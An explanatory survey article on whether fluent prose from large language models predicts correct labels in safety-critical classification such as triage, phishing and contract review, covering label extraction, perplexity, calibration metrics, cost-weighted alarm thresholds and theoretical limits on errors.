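# Fluency and Reliability of Large Language Models in Safety-Critical Classification

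## What fluency, accuracy and calibration mean and how they are measured

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It produces sentences by repeatedly choosing a token and adding it to the text. Developers also use these models for classification, which means choosing one label from a fixed set, such as an urgency level for a patient, harmful or harmless for a message, or phishing or genuine for an email. Classification is safety-critical when some wrong choices can cause serious harm.

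A model often gives its label inside a paragraph of explanation, which can read well even when the label is wrong. DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial plant, gives an example in *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*: a medical support system's advice is clinically coherent, but misplaced certainty leads to an overlooked condition. A reader with no other evidence may take good prose as a sign that the label is correct, so researchers have to measure the prose and the label separately.

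Fluency is how natural, coherent and on-topic a text reads, whether or not it is true. Accuracy is the share of cases a model labels correctly. Reliability is broader than accuracy. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines it as performing the intended function accurately, consistently and robustly, especially under difficult conditions. For a classifier, consistency means giving the same case the same label each time, even if someone rewords the question. Reliability should also include calibration, because people and software act on how confident a model appears. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

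### How a language model produces a label

Developers first train a base model, which only predicts text, and then use post-training to make it follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Neither stage necessarily adds a separate output for labels such as "urgent" and "not urgent". Without one, users have to get the label from the token probabilities or the written reply.

The way to get a probability for each option with the least computation is to look at a single token. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, did this with Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, two models whose weights anyone can download. They gave every option a code that is one token long, such as A, B, Yes or No, and told the model to reply with the code only. One pass through the network then gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. They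 kept only the probabilities of the codes and rescaled them to sum to 1. If A has probability 0.60, B has 0.20 and other tokens share the remaining 0.20, the rescaled figures are 0.75 and 0.25. In their tests, the valid codes held a median of 0.997 of the probability for Qwen and 1.000 for Gemma, so little was dropped.

Rescaling the probabilities of the permitted replies to sum to 100% can fail badly with another prompt. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked how many of 100 readers who had seen only a short note would answer it correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 such prompts, the most probable first token for Qwen3-4B was an answer letter, because the model was about to answer the quoted question instead of giving a forecast.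 The five permitted numbers had a median combined probability of around 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling turns even probabilities this small into ordinary-looking percentages. Across three Qwen3 models, forecasts obtained this way were no better than chance at separating readers who would be right from those who would be wrong.

One remedy is to write the start of the model's reply so that the letter, or here the number, comes next. The forecasts improved when Guo and colleagues began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". The same method helps when a program reads only the first token of a reply. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could be C", which such a program records as A.

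The remaining method is to let the model write freely and then extract the label from its prose. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026) uses a separate model for the extraction. That model is instructed not to solve the question itself, and it can report that the reply contains no clear answer or several conflicting ones. The choice of method can change the score. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared first tokens with written answers on MMLU, a large set of exam questions. Gemma-7b-Inst scored 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text, while Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2 scored almost the same either way, at 53.2% and 53.6%. Those are small models from 2023 and 2024, and the gap may differ for current ones. The choice matters for research on fluency in general, because an experimenter who rates the prose of a reply but takes the label from a first-token reading may be comparing the text with a decision it does not contain.

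Commercial models that write no text have also been available since September 2026. Jev, from TypeSafe AI, takes a case and a question and returns only numbers for categories, yes/no questions and ratings (Willison, 2026, *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*). Such a model can still pick the wrong label, although Jev's founder argues that a model that does not write cannot hallucinate (Almeida, 2026, *Introducing System One Models and Jev*). Models of this kind are useful here because their output is only a decision and its probability, with no fluent text.

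### The conventional alternative

A conventional classifier has one output for each label and generates no text. Developers train it on cases that people have already labelled. It learns from these cases how a particular group of people uses the labels, which may not be clear from the label names.

Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, measured how much that knowledge helps. They took 46 English test sets from published research and replaced each paper's own method with Jev, given a prompt and no training examples. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 test sets, including all 8 where that method had not learned from the paper's labelled data but only 4 of the 38 where it had. They picked many of the papers as likely hard cases, so these proportions describe only this sample. In one hate-speech set, the annotators had used "Incitement to Violence"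 for posts promoting in-group supremacy and hate groups. Jev applied the label literally and gave it to 85 posts, compared with the annotators' 150. Hospital urgency levels and content policies contain many such conventions. A language model can also learn them through training. After further training on 500 labelled examples, Qwen3.8-27B closed a median 97% of the gap between Jev and the published methods in 13 comparisons.

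The phrasing of the question also has no effect on a trained classifier, because it reads only the case. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) trained DistilBERT, a small text classifier, on computer-generated support tickets and emails, and it classified every new item correctly. Jev's accuracy on ticket priority varied by 24 percentage points when they reworded the same rule. Generated items follow templates, which are easy for a classifier to learn, so DistilBERT would not get a perfect score on real tickets. Still, a system with no fluency can classify very well. It remains an open question whether fluency, in models that produce it, carries information about the label.

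### Measuring fluency

Perplexity is the measure that needs no human reader. For a text of L tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/L) · Σ log P(token | the text before it) )

with the sum running over all the tokens. If a model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as though at each step the model had faced four equally likely choices. Lower means less surprising to the model that does the scoring. Stock phrases therefore do well whether or not they are true, and the correct name of a rare disease can do badly.

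Human ratings come closer to the ordinary meaning of fluency. In SummEval, a collection of 1,600 machine-written summaries, experts rated each summary separately for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency with the source article. Separate ratings are needed because a summary can earn full marks for fluency and still contradict its source. A single rating for "quality" mixes accuracy into the measure of fluency.

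Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so many researchers use software to score properties such as relevance or coherence. Deußer and colleagues compared Jev's marks with those of the SummEval experts and found that agreement depended on the property, with rank correlations of 0.64 for coherence, 0.53 for relevance and 0.50 for fluency, where 1 would mean identical orderings. Jev's fluency marks were also lower than the experts', with an average difference of 1.77 levels on a five-level scale. Qwen3.8-27B had a lower correlation for fluency, at 0.41. Automatic scores are therefore a rough substitute for human ratings, and a weak link between an automatic score and accuracy could be due to errors in the score.

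### Comparing models and comparing answers

"Does fluency predict accuracy?" can mean two things, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

Someone choosing between models wants to know whether the models that write better also classify better. This comparison needs one fluency figure and one accuracy figure per model, measured on the same material. Per-token perplexity is hard to compare across models because they split text into tokens differently. For a nurse looking at a single recommendation, the model is already fixed, and it would help to know whether its better-written answers are right more often than its clumsier ones.

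Suppose readers rate model A's answers 3.5 out of 5 for fluency on average and model B's 4.6, and that A is right on 70% of cases and B on 85%. Between the two models, fluency and accuracy rise together, perhaps because B had more training, which improves both. But if B's wrong answers also average 4.6, fluency doesn't help readers tell which 15 answers in every hundred need checking. The opposite pattern is also possible. A model might write less fluently on the cases it gets wrong and still be no more accurate overall than a less fluent model. If fluency and accuracy are linked within one model, the reason may be case difficulty, with easy cases producing both smooth text and correct labels. The nurse could still find that link useful, but it could disappear in a ward where all the cases are hard.

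### Where a confidence figure comes from

Researchers obtain a model's confidence in three main ways. Token probability is the probability the model assigns to the word or letter that stands for a label. Stated confidence is a number or phrase the model generates to rate the certainty of its answer. Sampling agreement is the share of repeated runs that give the same answer. If eight of ten runs end in "urgent", the agreement is 0.8. Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, tested 27 methods from these families on medical diagnosis and found that none was consistently best. Some stated-confidence methods did better than the other families on two sets of doctor–patient conversations but markedly worse on cases from licensing exams.

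Their list also includes perplexity as one of ten token-based measures of confidence, so researchers use the same quantity to measure both fluency and confidence. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, score an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, which is exactly 1 divided by its perplexity. A finding that low-perplexity answers are more often right may therefore reflect the model's confidence and have very little to do with how the answers read to a person.

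Each source has practical defects. Token probabilities are available only if the provider releases them, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable ones from DeepSeek's models or GPT-o3. They also note that once a model has written "the answer should be C" in its reasoning, the probability of C on the final line is bound to be high. Stated confidence is coarse. In one of their tests, on predicting lifespans, 91% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models and 61% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%. Sampling agreement requires many runs, and it can be high because the model keeps repeating the same mistake.

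Token probability also depends on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang tested this with five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its correctness label fixed and changing only the preceding text. The answers' average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the full prompt that had originally produced them. The change in text also affected how well token probability separated right answers from wrong ones. This is measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token probability's AUROC rose from 0.568 with the bare question to 0.757 with the full prompt. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702 on the same answers, which on average was higher than token probability's with the bare question but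 lower with the full prompt.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini on 50 hard science questions and found that sampling agreement had the highest rank correlation with correctness, at 0.31, compared with 0.21 for stated confidence. With so few questions, the difference is well within the noise. Neither correlation is high enough for the measure to be the only basis for deciding when a model should abstain, that is, decline to give a label or pass the case to a person.

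### Calibration in numbers

Write cᵢ for the confidence of answer i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, for N answers in all. Three formulas cover most of the literature:

- Overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy, when the difference is positive.
- Expected calibration error (ECE) = Σ (nₘ/N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|, where m runs over groups of answers with similar confidence and nₘ is the size of a group.
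- Brier score = (1/N) · Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

In a hypothetical set of 100 cases, a model classifies 60 with 0.95 confidence, 51 of them correctly, and the other 40 with 0.70 confidence, 26 of them correctly.

| Confidence | Cases | Right | Accuracy in group | Gap | Share of ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| All | 100 | 77 | 0.77 | | 0.08 |

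Mean confidence is (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.70)/100 = 0.85, so overconfidence is 0.85 − 0.77 = 0.08. For comparison, Michael and colleagues found average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79% across 11 models released in 2024 and 2025, a difference of 9 points. The Brier score averages the squared errors of the 51 right and 9 wrong answers at 0.95 confidence and the 26 right and 14 wrong answers at 0.70, which gives (51 × 0.05² + 9 × 0.95² + 26 × 0.30² + 14 × 0.70²)/100 ≈ 0.175. The nine wrong answers at 0.95 account for nearly half of this score.

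ECE equals overconfidence in this example only because the model is overconfident in both groups. If the model had got 34 of the 40 less confident answers right, its accuracy would be 0.85, equal to its mean confidence. Overconfidence would then be zero, but ECE would rise to 0.12 because the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

Chance also pushes ECE above zero, so Sharma and colleagues compare each ECE with the value expected from a perfectly calibrated model with the same confidences and number of cases. For the 100 cases above, that value is about 0.036, so an ECE of 0.08 is roughly twice what chance alone would produce. An ECE of 0.04 on a test of 100 cases would not be evidence of miscalibration.

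A second model gets the same 77 cases right but gives 0.77 as its confidence every time. Its ECE is 0, a perfect score, but its confidence is no help in finding the 23 errors. Staff with time to recheck 40 cases would find 14 mistakes by checking the 40 to which the first model gave 0.70. With the second model, they would have to pick at random and would find about nine. The ability to rank right answers above wrong ones is called discrimination. Measured by AUROC, it is 0.64 for the first model and 0.5 for the second. The Brier score, which reflects both calibration and discrimination, is slightly better for the first model, at 0.175 against 0.177.

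The same reasoning applies to using fluency as a warning sign. If nearly every answer from a model gets top marks for prose, those marks are like the constant 0.77, and no adjustment can turn them into a ranking of the answers.

A model can also discriminate very well while its probabilities are off. On 116 messages, some containing prompt injections (hidden instructions meant to hijack a model), Deußer and colleagues found that Jev had an AUROC of 0.982. But an alarm threshold of 0.5 caught only half of the attacks, because Jev gave the rest lower probabilities. Moving the threshold or rescaling the probabilities can fix this kind of error without changing the order of the cases.

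### When one error is worse than the other

Accuracy counts every mistake equally. Deußer and colleagues tested Qwen3.8-27B on 755 clauses from German consumer contracts, 4.9% of which were legally void. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the model labelled no clause void, yet its accuracy was about 95%. In medicine, the comparable failure is undertriage, which means assigning a patient a lower urgency than the case requires.

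Decision theory deals with this by combining probabilities with costs, which, as *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it* (2026) notes, is why the probabilities themselves have to be reliable. Let p be the probability that a case is dangerous, M the cost of missing it and F the cost of a false alarm. Letting the case pass costs p × M on average, and raising the alarm costs (1 − p) × F. The alarm is the cheaper choice whenever

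p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm should sound whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. An answer of "harmless" at 97% confidence leaves a 3% chance of danger, so it should trigger the alarm even though it sounds reassuring.

Large errors in the middle of the scale then matter less than small ones near the bottom. A model that reports a 60% chance of danger where the true rate is 90% is off by 30 points, but the case triggers the alarm either way. If a model assigns a 1% chance of danger to 1,000 cases and 4% of them are dangerous, it lets them all pass and misses 40 dangerous cases. Those misses do as much harm as 2,000 false alarms, whereas flagging every case would have produced 960. An ECE calculation would show a gap of only 0.03 for these cases.

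The usual ways of measuring and reporting confidence are too coarse to detect this. With 15 groups of equal width, a common choice, the top group contains every answer with confidence between 93.3% and 100%. It therefore includes all "harmless" verdicts with a danger probability from zero to 6.7%, on both sides of the 2% threshold, and errors in opposite directions cancel. A model that reports confidence in steps of 5% cannot report 2%. Even Jev's two decimal places are barely enough, since a reported 0.02 could mean anything from 0.015 to 0.025, and the exact threshold is 0.0196.

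Sharma and colleagues tried the cost rule on 500 generated emails, about half of them phishing, with a miss costing as much as 20 false alarms. At that ratio, the rule flags any email with a phishing probability above 1/21, or 4.8%. Jev was underconfident about legitimate mail and put nearly all of it above that threshold, so the rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails. They saw a similar problem on support tickets, where ranking a ticket too low cost twice as much per level as ranking it too high. Applying the rule to Jev's probabilities instead of taking its top answer raised the cost from 1,080 to 2,300 per 10,000 decisions. For Kev-4B, a weaker open model, the rule cut the cost from 8,980 to 5,000. Yet Jev's confidence was the best, or tied for the best, at ranking its own answers by how likely they were to be wrong on these tasks.

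When evaluators don't trust the probabilities that far, they can limit false alarms instead. Recall at a fixed false positive rate is the share of dangerous cases a model catches when the threshold keeps false alarms below a set limit, such as 5 in 100 harmless cases. It depends on how the model ranks the cases and is unaffected by whether 2% of the cases given a 2% probability are actually dangerous. Someone still has to choose the threshold using past cases, and at a hospital with different patients it may produce more false alarms or misses than it did in the test.

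## What training on text does and does not guarantee about labels

The rule for weighing misses against false alarms requires a probability of danger that matches how often such cases turn out to be dangerous. Developers train a base model to predict the next token in documents people have written, and a label is one of those tokens. This training pushes the model's probability for a label towards how often that label appears in similar text, rather than how often such cases are dangerous.

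Developers score each prediction with log loss, also called cross-entropy, which is −log P(the token that came next). Its average over a text is the logarithm of the perplexity, so lowering one lowers the other. Suppose that in many places a model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative 0.1, but the first token follows just 70% of the time. The average loss in those places is 0.76, using natural logarithms. With probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 it would be 0.61, the lowest possible for a model that can't tell the places apart. Training adjusts the probabilities to lower the loss, so it moves the 0.9 down toward 0.7.

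A model can be well calibrated without finding the true probabilities. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, proved that it is enough if no gradual readjustment of the model's probabilities, such as turning every 0.9 into 0.7, would lower the loss by much. They consider it plausible that well-trained networks meet this condition, but did not prove it. Some evidence that they do comes from a 2023 OpenAI plot, reprinted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), in which the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on questions with the options A, B, C and D.

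The probability still describes what a document is likely to contain. Imagine that 80% of the notes about older patients with nausea and jaw pain continue with "routine", although a third of those patients were having a heart attack. A perfectly calibrated predictor of such notes would give "urgent" a probability of no more than 0.2. Holtzman, West and colleagues point out in *Surface Form Competition* (2021) that language models capture only what people are likely to write. *Innovation* (2026) describes a framework that defines a fact as any statement the source of the training documents could produce. Under this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia.

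### One label in several wordings

Even where the text is right, the probability of a label's exact wording can be a poor guide to the probability of its meaning. Holtzman and colleagues call this problem surface form competition. In their example, a model must choose what a person should use to submerge himself in water from a coffee cup, a whirlpool bath, a cup and a puddle. "Bathtub" is not an option, but it is a good answer and much more common than "whirlpool bath", so it takes probability away from the only sensible option. Similarly, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranks "Canada" higher if the other option is written "U.S. of A."

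Their correction divides each option's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral phrase such as "the answer is:". The resulting score measures how much the question raises an option's probability, even if the option's wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model (2020), the correction increased accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on a set of school science questions and from 47.2% to 58.4% on sorting questions by type. It slightly lowered accuracy on sorting news by topic, from 75.4% to 74.7%. The correction was best or tied for best on 10 of the 16 test sets.

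Holtzman and colleagues also tried to remove the competition by reversing cause-and-effect sentences, so that the options came first and the model scored the same ending each time. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are equally good reasons for a bar to close, but the first was about 55 times as probable when the model scored them directly. After the reversal, the two scored almost the same. They conclude that competition is the main reason raw probabilities do badly, but their accuracy figures support this less clearly. For the four GPT-3 models, reversing the sentences changed the accuracy of raw probabilities by between −1.6 and +1.0 percentage points, whereas the correction added 1.2 to 6.0 points on the original sentences. The reversed sentences read less naturally, which may have hidden a gain. But the correction also removes any general advantage of stock phrases, which could improve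 accuracy even where no synonyms compete.

Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, give a simple test for whether competition from synonyms could have changed a decision. They add up the probability of all the listed options. If the remainder is smaller than the gap between the top two, synonyms cannot reverse their order. For example, with 0.55 on "whirlpool bath" and 0.35 on "puddle", the remaining 0.10 could raise "puddle" to 0.45 at most. When the prompt listed the options, each with a letter, and gave one worked example, all six models they tested put nearly all the probability on the options. As the probability on the options increased, accuracy rose in FLAN-T5 and text-davinci-003, which had been trained to follow instructions, but fell in GPT-3 curie and OPT 30B, which had not.

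One-letter codes therefore fix most of the problem with choosing a label. Where the labels are words, confidence can be wrong even if the choice is right. Suppose the permitted labels are "urgent" and "routine", and a model gives "urgent" a probability of 0.40, "routine" 0.10 and "minor" 0.30, with the rest on irrelevant tokens. Rescaling the probabilities of the two permitted labels to sum to 1 gives "urgent" 0.80, but if "minor" counts as "routine", "urgent" gets 0.50. Confidence can also be too low, when the leading label is the one with synonyms.

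In practice, the result seems to be overconfidence. In *The Silent Vote*, Badhe, Tiwari and Shah (2026) tested only two small models, on online comments labelled for toxicity. They took the 50 most probable tokens and credited each one to the labels whose internal representations it closely resembled. ECE fell from 0.482 to 0.108 for Qwen-3-1.7B and from 0.395 to 0.092 for Phi-4-mini. AUROC also rose, so the method did more than shrink every probability towards the middle.

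Labels of several tokens add a further distortion, because a phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and each extra token can only lower it. Dividing by length does not reliably correct this. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B had an average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, here averaged over the labels) of 30.6 with raw label probabilities, 24.9 after length normalisation and 46.7 with the paper's own correction. If a hospital uses a model to choose between "urgent" and "can safely wait until tomorrow", rewording the second label could change which patients are classed as urgent.

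### When perplexity favours the less accurate model

Perplexity needs no labelled decisions, only text, so developers often use it to choose between models. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, examined when this goes wrong. The simplest case is a choice between two labels by a model that has the same confidence c in every answer and is right in a share a of cases. The average log loss on the correct labels is

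log-perplexity = −a · log c − (1 − a) · log(1 − c).

| Accuracy | Confidence in every answer | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.999 | 0.692 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.325 | 1.38 |
| 90% | 0.60 | 0.551 | 1.74 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.500 | 1.65 |

A model that is right 90% of the time at 0.999 confidence has a higher log loss than one that is right 80% of the time at 0.80. Nearly all of its loss comes from the wrong answers, each of which has a loss of −log 0.001, or 6.9. It would need an accuracy of about 92.8% to match the other model. Too little confidence can also make a more accurate model score worse, as the third row shows. With confidence of 0.90, the same labels would easily score better.

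Veličković and colleagues plot iso-perplexity curves, which show the accuracy a model needs at each level of confidence to keep its perplexity constant. For a model that starts out right half the time, many increases in confidence require accuracy to rise by 5 to 10 percentage points or more before perplexity improves, and a model with complete confidence must make no mistakes. For a model that starts out accurate but hesitant, the curves first slope down as confidence rises, so perplexity can improve while accuracy drops.

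Whether this is a defect depends on how the output is used. Someone who acts only on the top label should choose the first model in the table, which makes 100 errors per 1,000 cases, over the last, which makes 200. Someone who puts the raw probabilities into the cost rule, with a miss 50 times as bad as a false alarm, may prefer the last, because a "harmless" verdict at 0.999 from the first model raises no alarm even though one in ten of its answers is wrong. Perplexity correctly penalises this confidence, but a buyer can't tell from a high figure whether the labels or the probabilities are bad. Bad probabilities are much easier to repair.

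Perplexity was a worse guide to accuracy on unfamiliar data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether strings of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the same lengths, lower perplexity went with higher accuracy, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. A hospital that uses a model on patients unlike those in its test data faces the same kind of shift, although medicine is very different from counting bits.

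### A wrong label inside a long text

When a model gives the correct label a low probability, perplexity rises sharply if the label is the whole answer, but only slightly if it is one token in a paragraph. If the probability of the correct label in a 200-token reply falls from 0.99 to 0.01 and nothing else changes, the reply's perplexity rises by only 2.3%. In *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026) found a related problem in four base models. When two sentences differed in one or a few decisive words, those words never accounted for the whole difference in perplexity.

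Veličković and colleagues proved that the dilution has no limit for one task, copying a string of zeros and ones. They assume that the model is a decoder-only Transformer, which reads from left to right, and that the numbers it uses to encode positions stay within fixed bounds, as in most current models. They also assume that it always outputs the more probable bit and that no probability falls below some tiny minimum.

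The proof relies on a continuity theorem from Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*. For any such model, and any limit on how far its output probabilities may move, there is some fraction of the input that one can change without exceeding that limit, provided that the last token stays the same. The fraction is the same for inputs of every length. The argument then has three steps:

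1. Take a string that the model copies correctly at any length, with a probability for each bit that stays above one half by some fixed margin.
2. Flip one bit. In a long enough string, one bit is less than the permitted fraction, so every output probability moves by less than the margin. The model still outputs the original string, which is now wrong in one place.
3. Measure the perplexity of the correct answer, which is the string with the flipped bit. One token has a high loss, but the minimum probability caps it, and dividing by the length makes it negligible.

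If a model assigns a probability of 0.999 to each correct bit in a 1,000-bit string and one in a million to the single flipped bit, the perplexity is 1.015, compared with 1.001 for the string that the model copies correctly. If the model copies the original with complete certainty, the perplexity of the failed copy approaches 1, the best possible value, as the string gets longer. The error also contributes less and less to training, because the training loss is an average over tokens too.

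Tests with a small Transformer trained on copying and with Gemma 3 4B, a general model, showed the predicted pattern, although Gemma's results were noisy. Pasten and colleagues gave several models a row of 190 zeros and then 100 versions of it, each with one digit changed. No model predicted a different next digit for any of the changed versions. When the researchers also varied where in the row the changes fell, changes near the end had the most effect and those near the start had almost none.

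Continuity could matter for labels because one word can decide a case. Two long patient records may differ only in whether the patient "reports" or "denies" chest pain. If the records are long enough and the model is confident about one, it must give the other the same label, so at least one of the labels is wrong. But the theorem does not show how often such pairs occur or how long the records must be for any particular deployed model, and that length could be longer than any real record. It proves that a model can have low perplexity and still give a wrong output, so low perplexity does not guarantee correct labels, but it does not show how useful perplexity is on average.

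### Why a calibrated model still makes mistakes

Kalai and colleagues ask how often a base model must generate falsehoods even if its training text contains none. They compare generating statements with the easier-looking task of classifying them as valid or invalid. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an erroneous set E. The classification test draws half its items from the training distribution, which contains only valid statements, and half at random from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous statements, and reject it otherwise. Then

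generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all accepted statements together and the probability that they have in the training distribution.

The bound follows from counting the classifier's mistakes. Twice its error rate is the share of valid items it rejects plus the share of erroneous items it accepts. Every accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors accepted is no larger than the probability that the model generates an accepted error. The share of valid items rejected is within δ of the probability that the model generates a rejected statement, whether erroneous or valid. Rejected errors also count toward the model's generation error, and the rejected valid statements have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|.

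Log loss keeps δ small for the same reason that it brings an overconfident 0.9 down to 0.7. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all accepted statements up or down would reduce the loss. On facts without a pattern, the resulting calibration causes a base model to make errors. For a birthday, there are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid replies to errors, |V|/|E|, is about 0.005. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of birthday statements and δ is close to zero, the model generates false birthdays at least 19% of the time. A related theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% wrong. A model can avoid these errors by answering from a database and otherwise replying "I don't know", but then it is no longer calibrated to the training text.

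With a short list of labels, |V|/|E| is large and the first bound becomes useless. For questions with C options and exactly one right answer, Kalai and colleagues prove instead that

generation error ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × the lowest classification error possible for that type of model.

For five triage levels, the multiplier is 1.6. If no model of the type could classify proposed labels as right or wrong with less than 5% error, each would give at least 8% of its probability to wrong levels. An old kind of model that predicts each word from the previous two illustrates the result. It cannot distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from the same sentence with "He", so it must be wrong half the time about whether "her mind" or "his mind" comes next, even though both endings are grammatical.

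Nobody knows the lowest possible error for a current large model. On many tasks it may be close to zero, which would make the bound uninformative. The theorem also assumes that the prompt determines the right answer, so it does not apply to a triage note that omits the deciding symptom.

Their second argument concerns post-training. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while abstaining earns 0. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. If t = 0.9, the penalty is 9 points, and an answer with an 80% chance of being right scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so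 it is better to abstain.

The proof about guessing shows which strategy is best under a given scoring rule. Experiments are needed to measure how far post-training moves a model towards that strategy. For safety-critical labels, allowing abstention is only part of the remedy, because right-or-wrong grading rewards a model for answering "harmless" at 97% confidence, even where weighing the harm of each possible error would call for an alarm.

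### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) found in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* that a base model's repeated answers to a question can be used to tell which answers to doubt. They asked each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, so that different wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris" didn't split an answer's share. They took the share of the largest group, a measure of sampling agreement, as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, across all the questions where 70% of replies agree, the most common answer should be right 70% of the time.

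Next-token training does not directly optimize calibration over groups of answers. Nakkiran and colleagues give a three-step explanation of why it arises, and fully prove only the first step. They prove that, for any chosen grouping of answers, a model is calibrated exactly when no readjustment of its confidence in the top group would reduce its log loss. They then assume that training finds every such improvement that is easy for the model to learn. Finally, they argue that the improvement is easy to learn when the model can predict, before writing its first token, how its own answers will be distributed. They prove only that a small addition to the network could then make the adjustment, and leave open whether training would find it.

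More than 650 evaluations fitted the explanation. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from several families, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral, on trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. More accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones. When base models wrote out their reasoning on mathematics problems before answering, they became underconfident. Their most common answer was almost always right, but many individual attempts reached a different answer. The explanation does not cover this case, because a model usually cannot predict the result of a long calculation before doing it.

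This is compatible with the lower bounds on error. A calibrated base model that does not know a birthday should spread its answers over many dates, so each reply is probably wrong, and the disagreement between replies reveals this. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, a post-trained model, gave three different wrong dates in three attempts at one person's birthday. Each date looks like a normal answer, so a person who reads only one reply does not see the variation that would warn them.

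Most deployed models do not meet the conditions because their post-training does not minimise log loss, and many of the post-trained models in these tests were overconfident. The questions must also resemble the training text. Nakkiran and colleagues would not expect calibration on questions based on common misconceptions, where the usual written answer is false. The argument also requires that no easy improvement remains on the particular kind of question, so good calibration over the whole training text is not enough. Triage notes or phishing emails may make up too little of the training text to meet this requirement.

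Their experiments also measured only the confidence of the most common answer, and did not check calibration separately for each answer. Suppose a model labels 1,000 messages with 97% confidence, half of them "harmless" and half "dangerous", and makes 30 mistakes. The model is perfectly calibrated by this measure, but if all 30 mistakes are among the "harmless" verdicts, 6% of those messages are dangerous, twice the 3% that the confidence implies.

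## Studies that compare how well answers read with whether they are right

A well-calibrated model can still give wrong answers that look like its right ones. No proof shows how often this happens in the models people use, so researchers score the same outputs separately for text quality and correctness. Most text-quality scores measure something close to fluency, such as whether an answer is on topic, rather than fluency alone, which limits what their correlation with correctness can show.

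### Relevance and correctness in legal answers

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, put 737 free-text questions to 15 models without internet access, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Software scored each of the 11,055 answers from 0 to 1 for relevance and for correctness. For relevance, a language model rated how directly the answer addressed the question, whether or not it was right. For correctness, language models compared the answer with one written by legal experts. Factual agreement made up three quarters of the correctness score, and similarity in meaning made up the rest.

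Nearly all the models stayed on topic, with average relevance between 0.73 and 0.82. Correctness averaged only 0.37, and 39% of answers scored below 0.3. Across all the answers, the rank correlation between relevance and correctness was 0.08. Assuming the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution, someone who rechecked the less relevant half of the answers would catch about 53% of the less correct half, compared with 50% if they picked at random.

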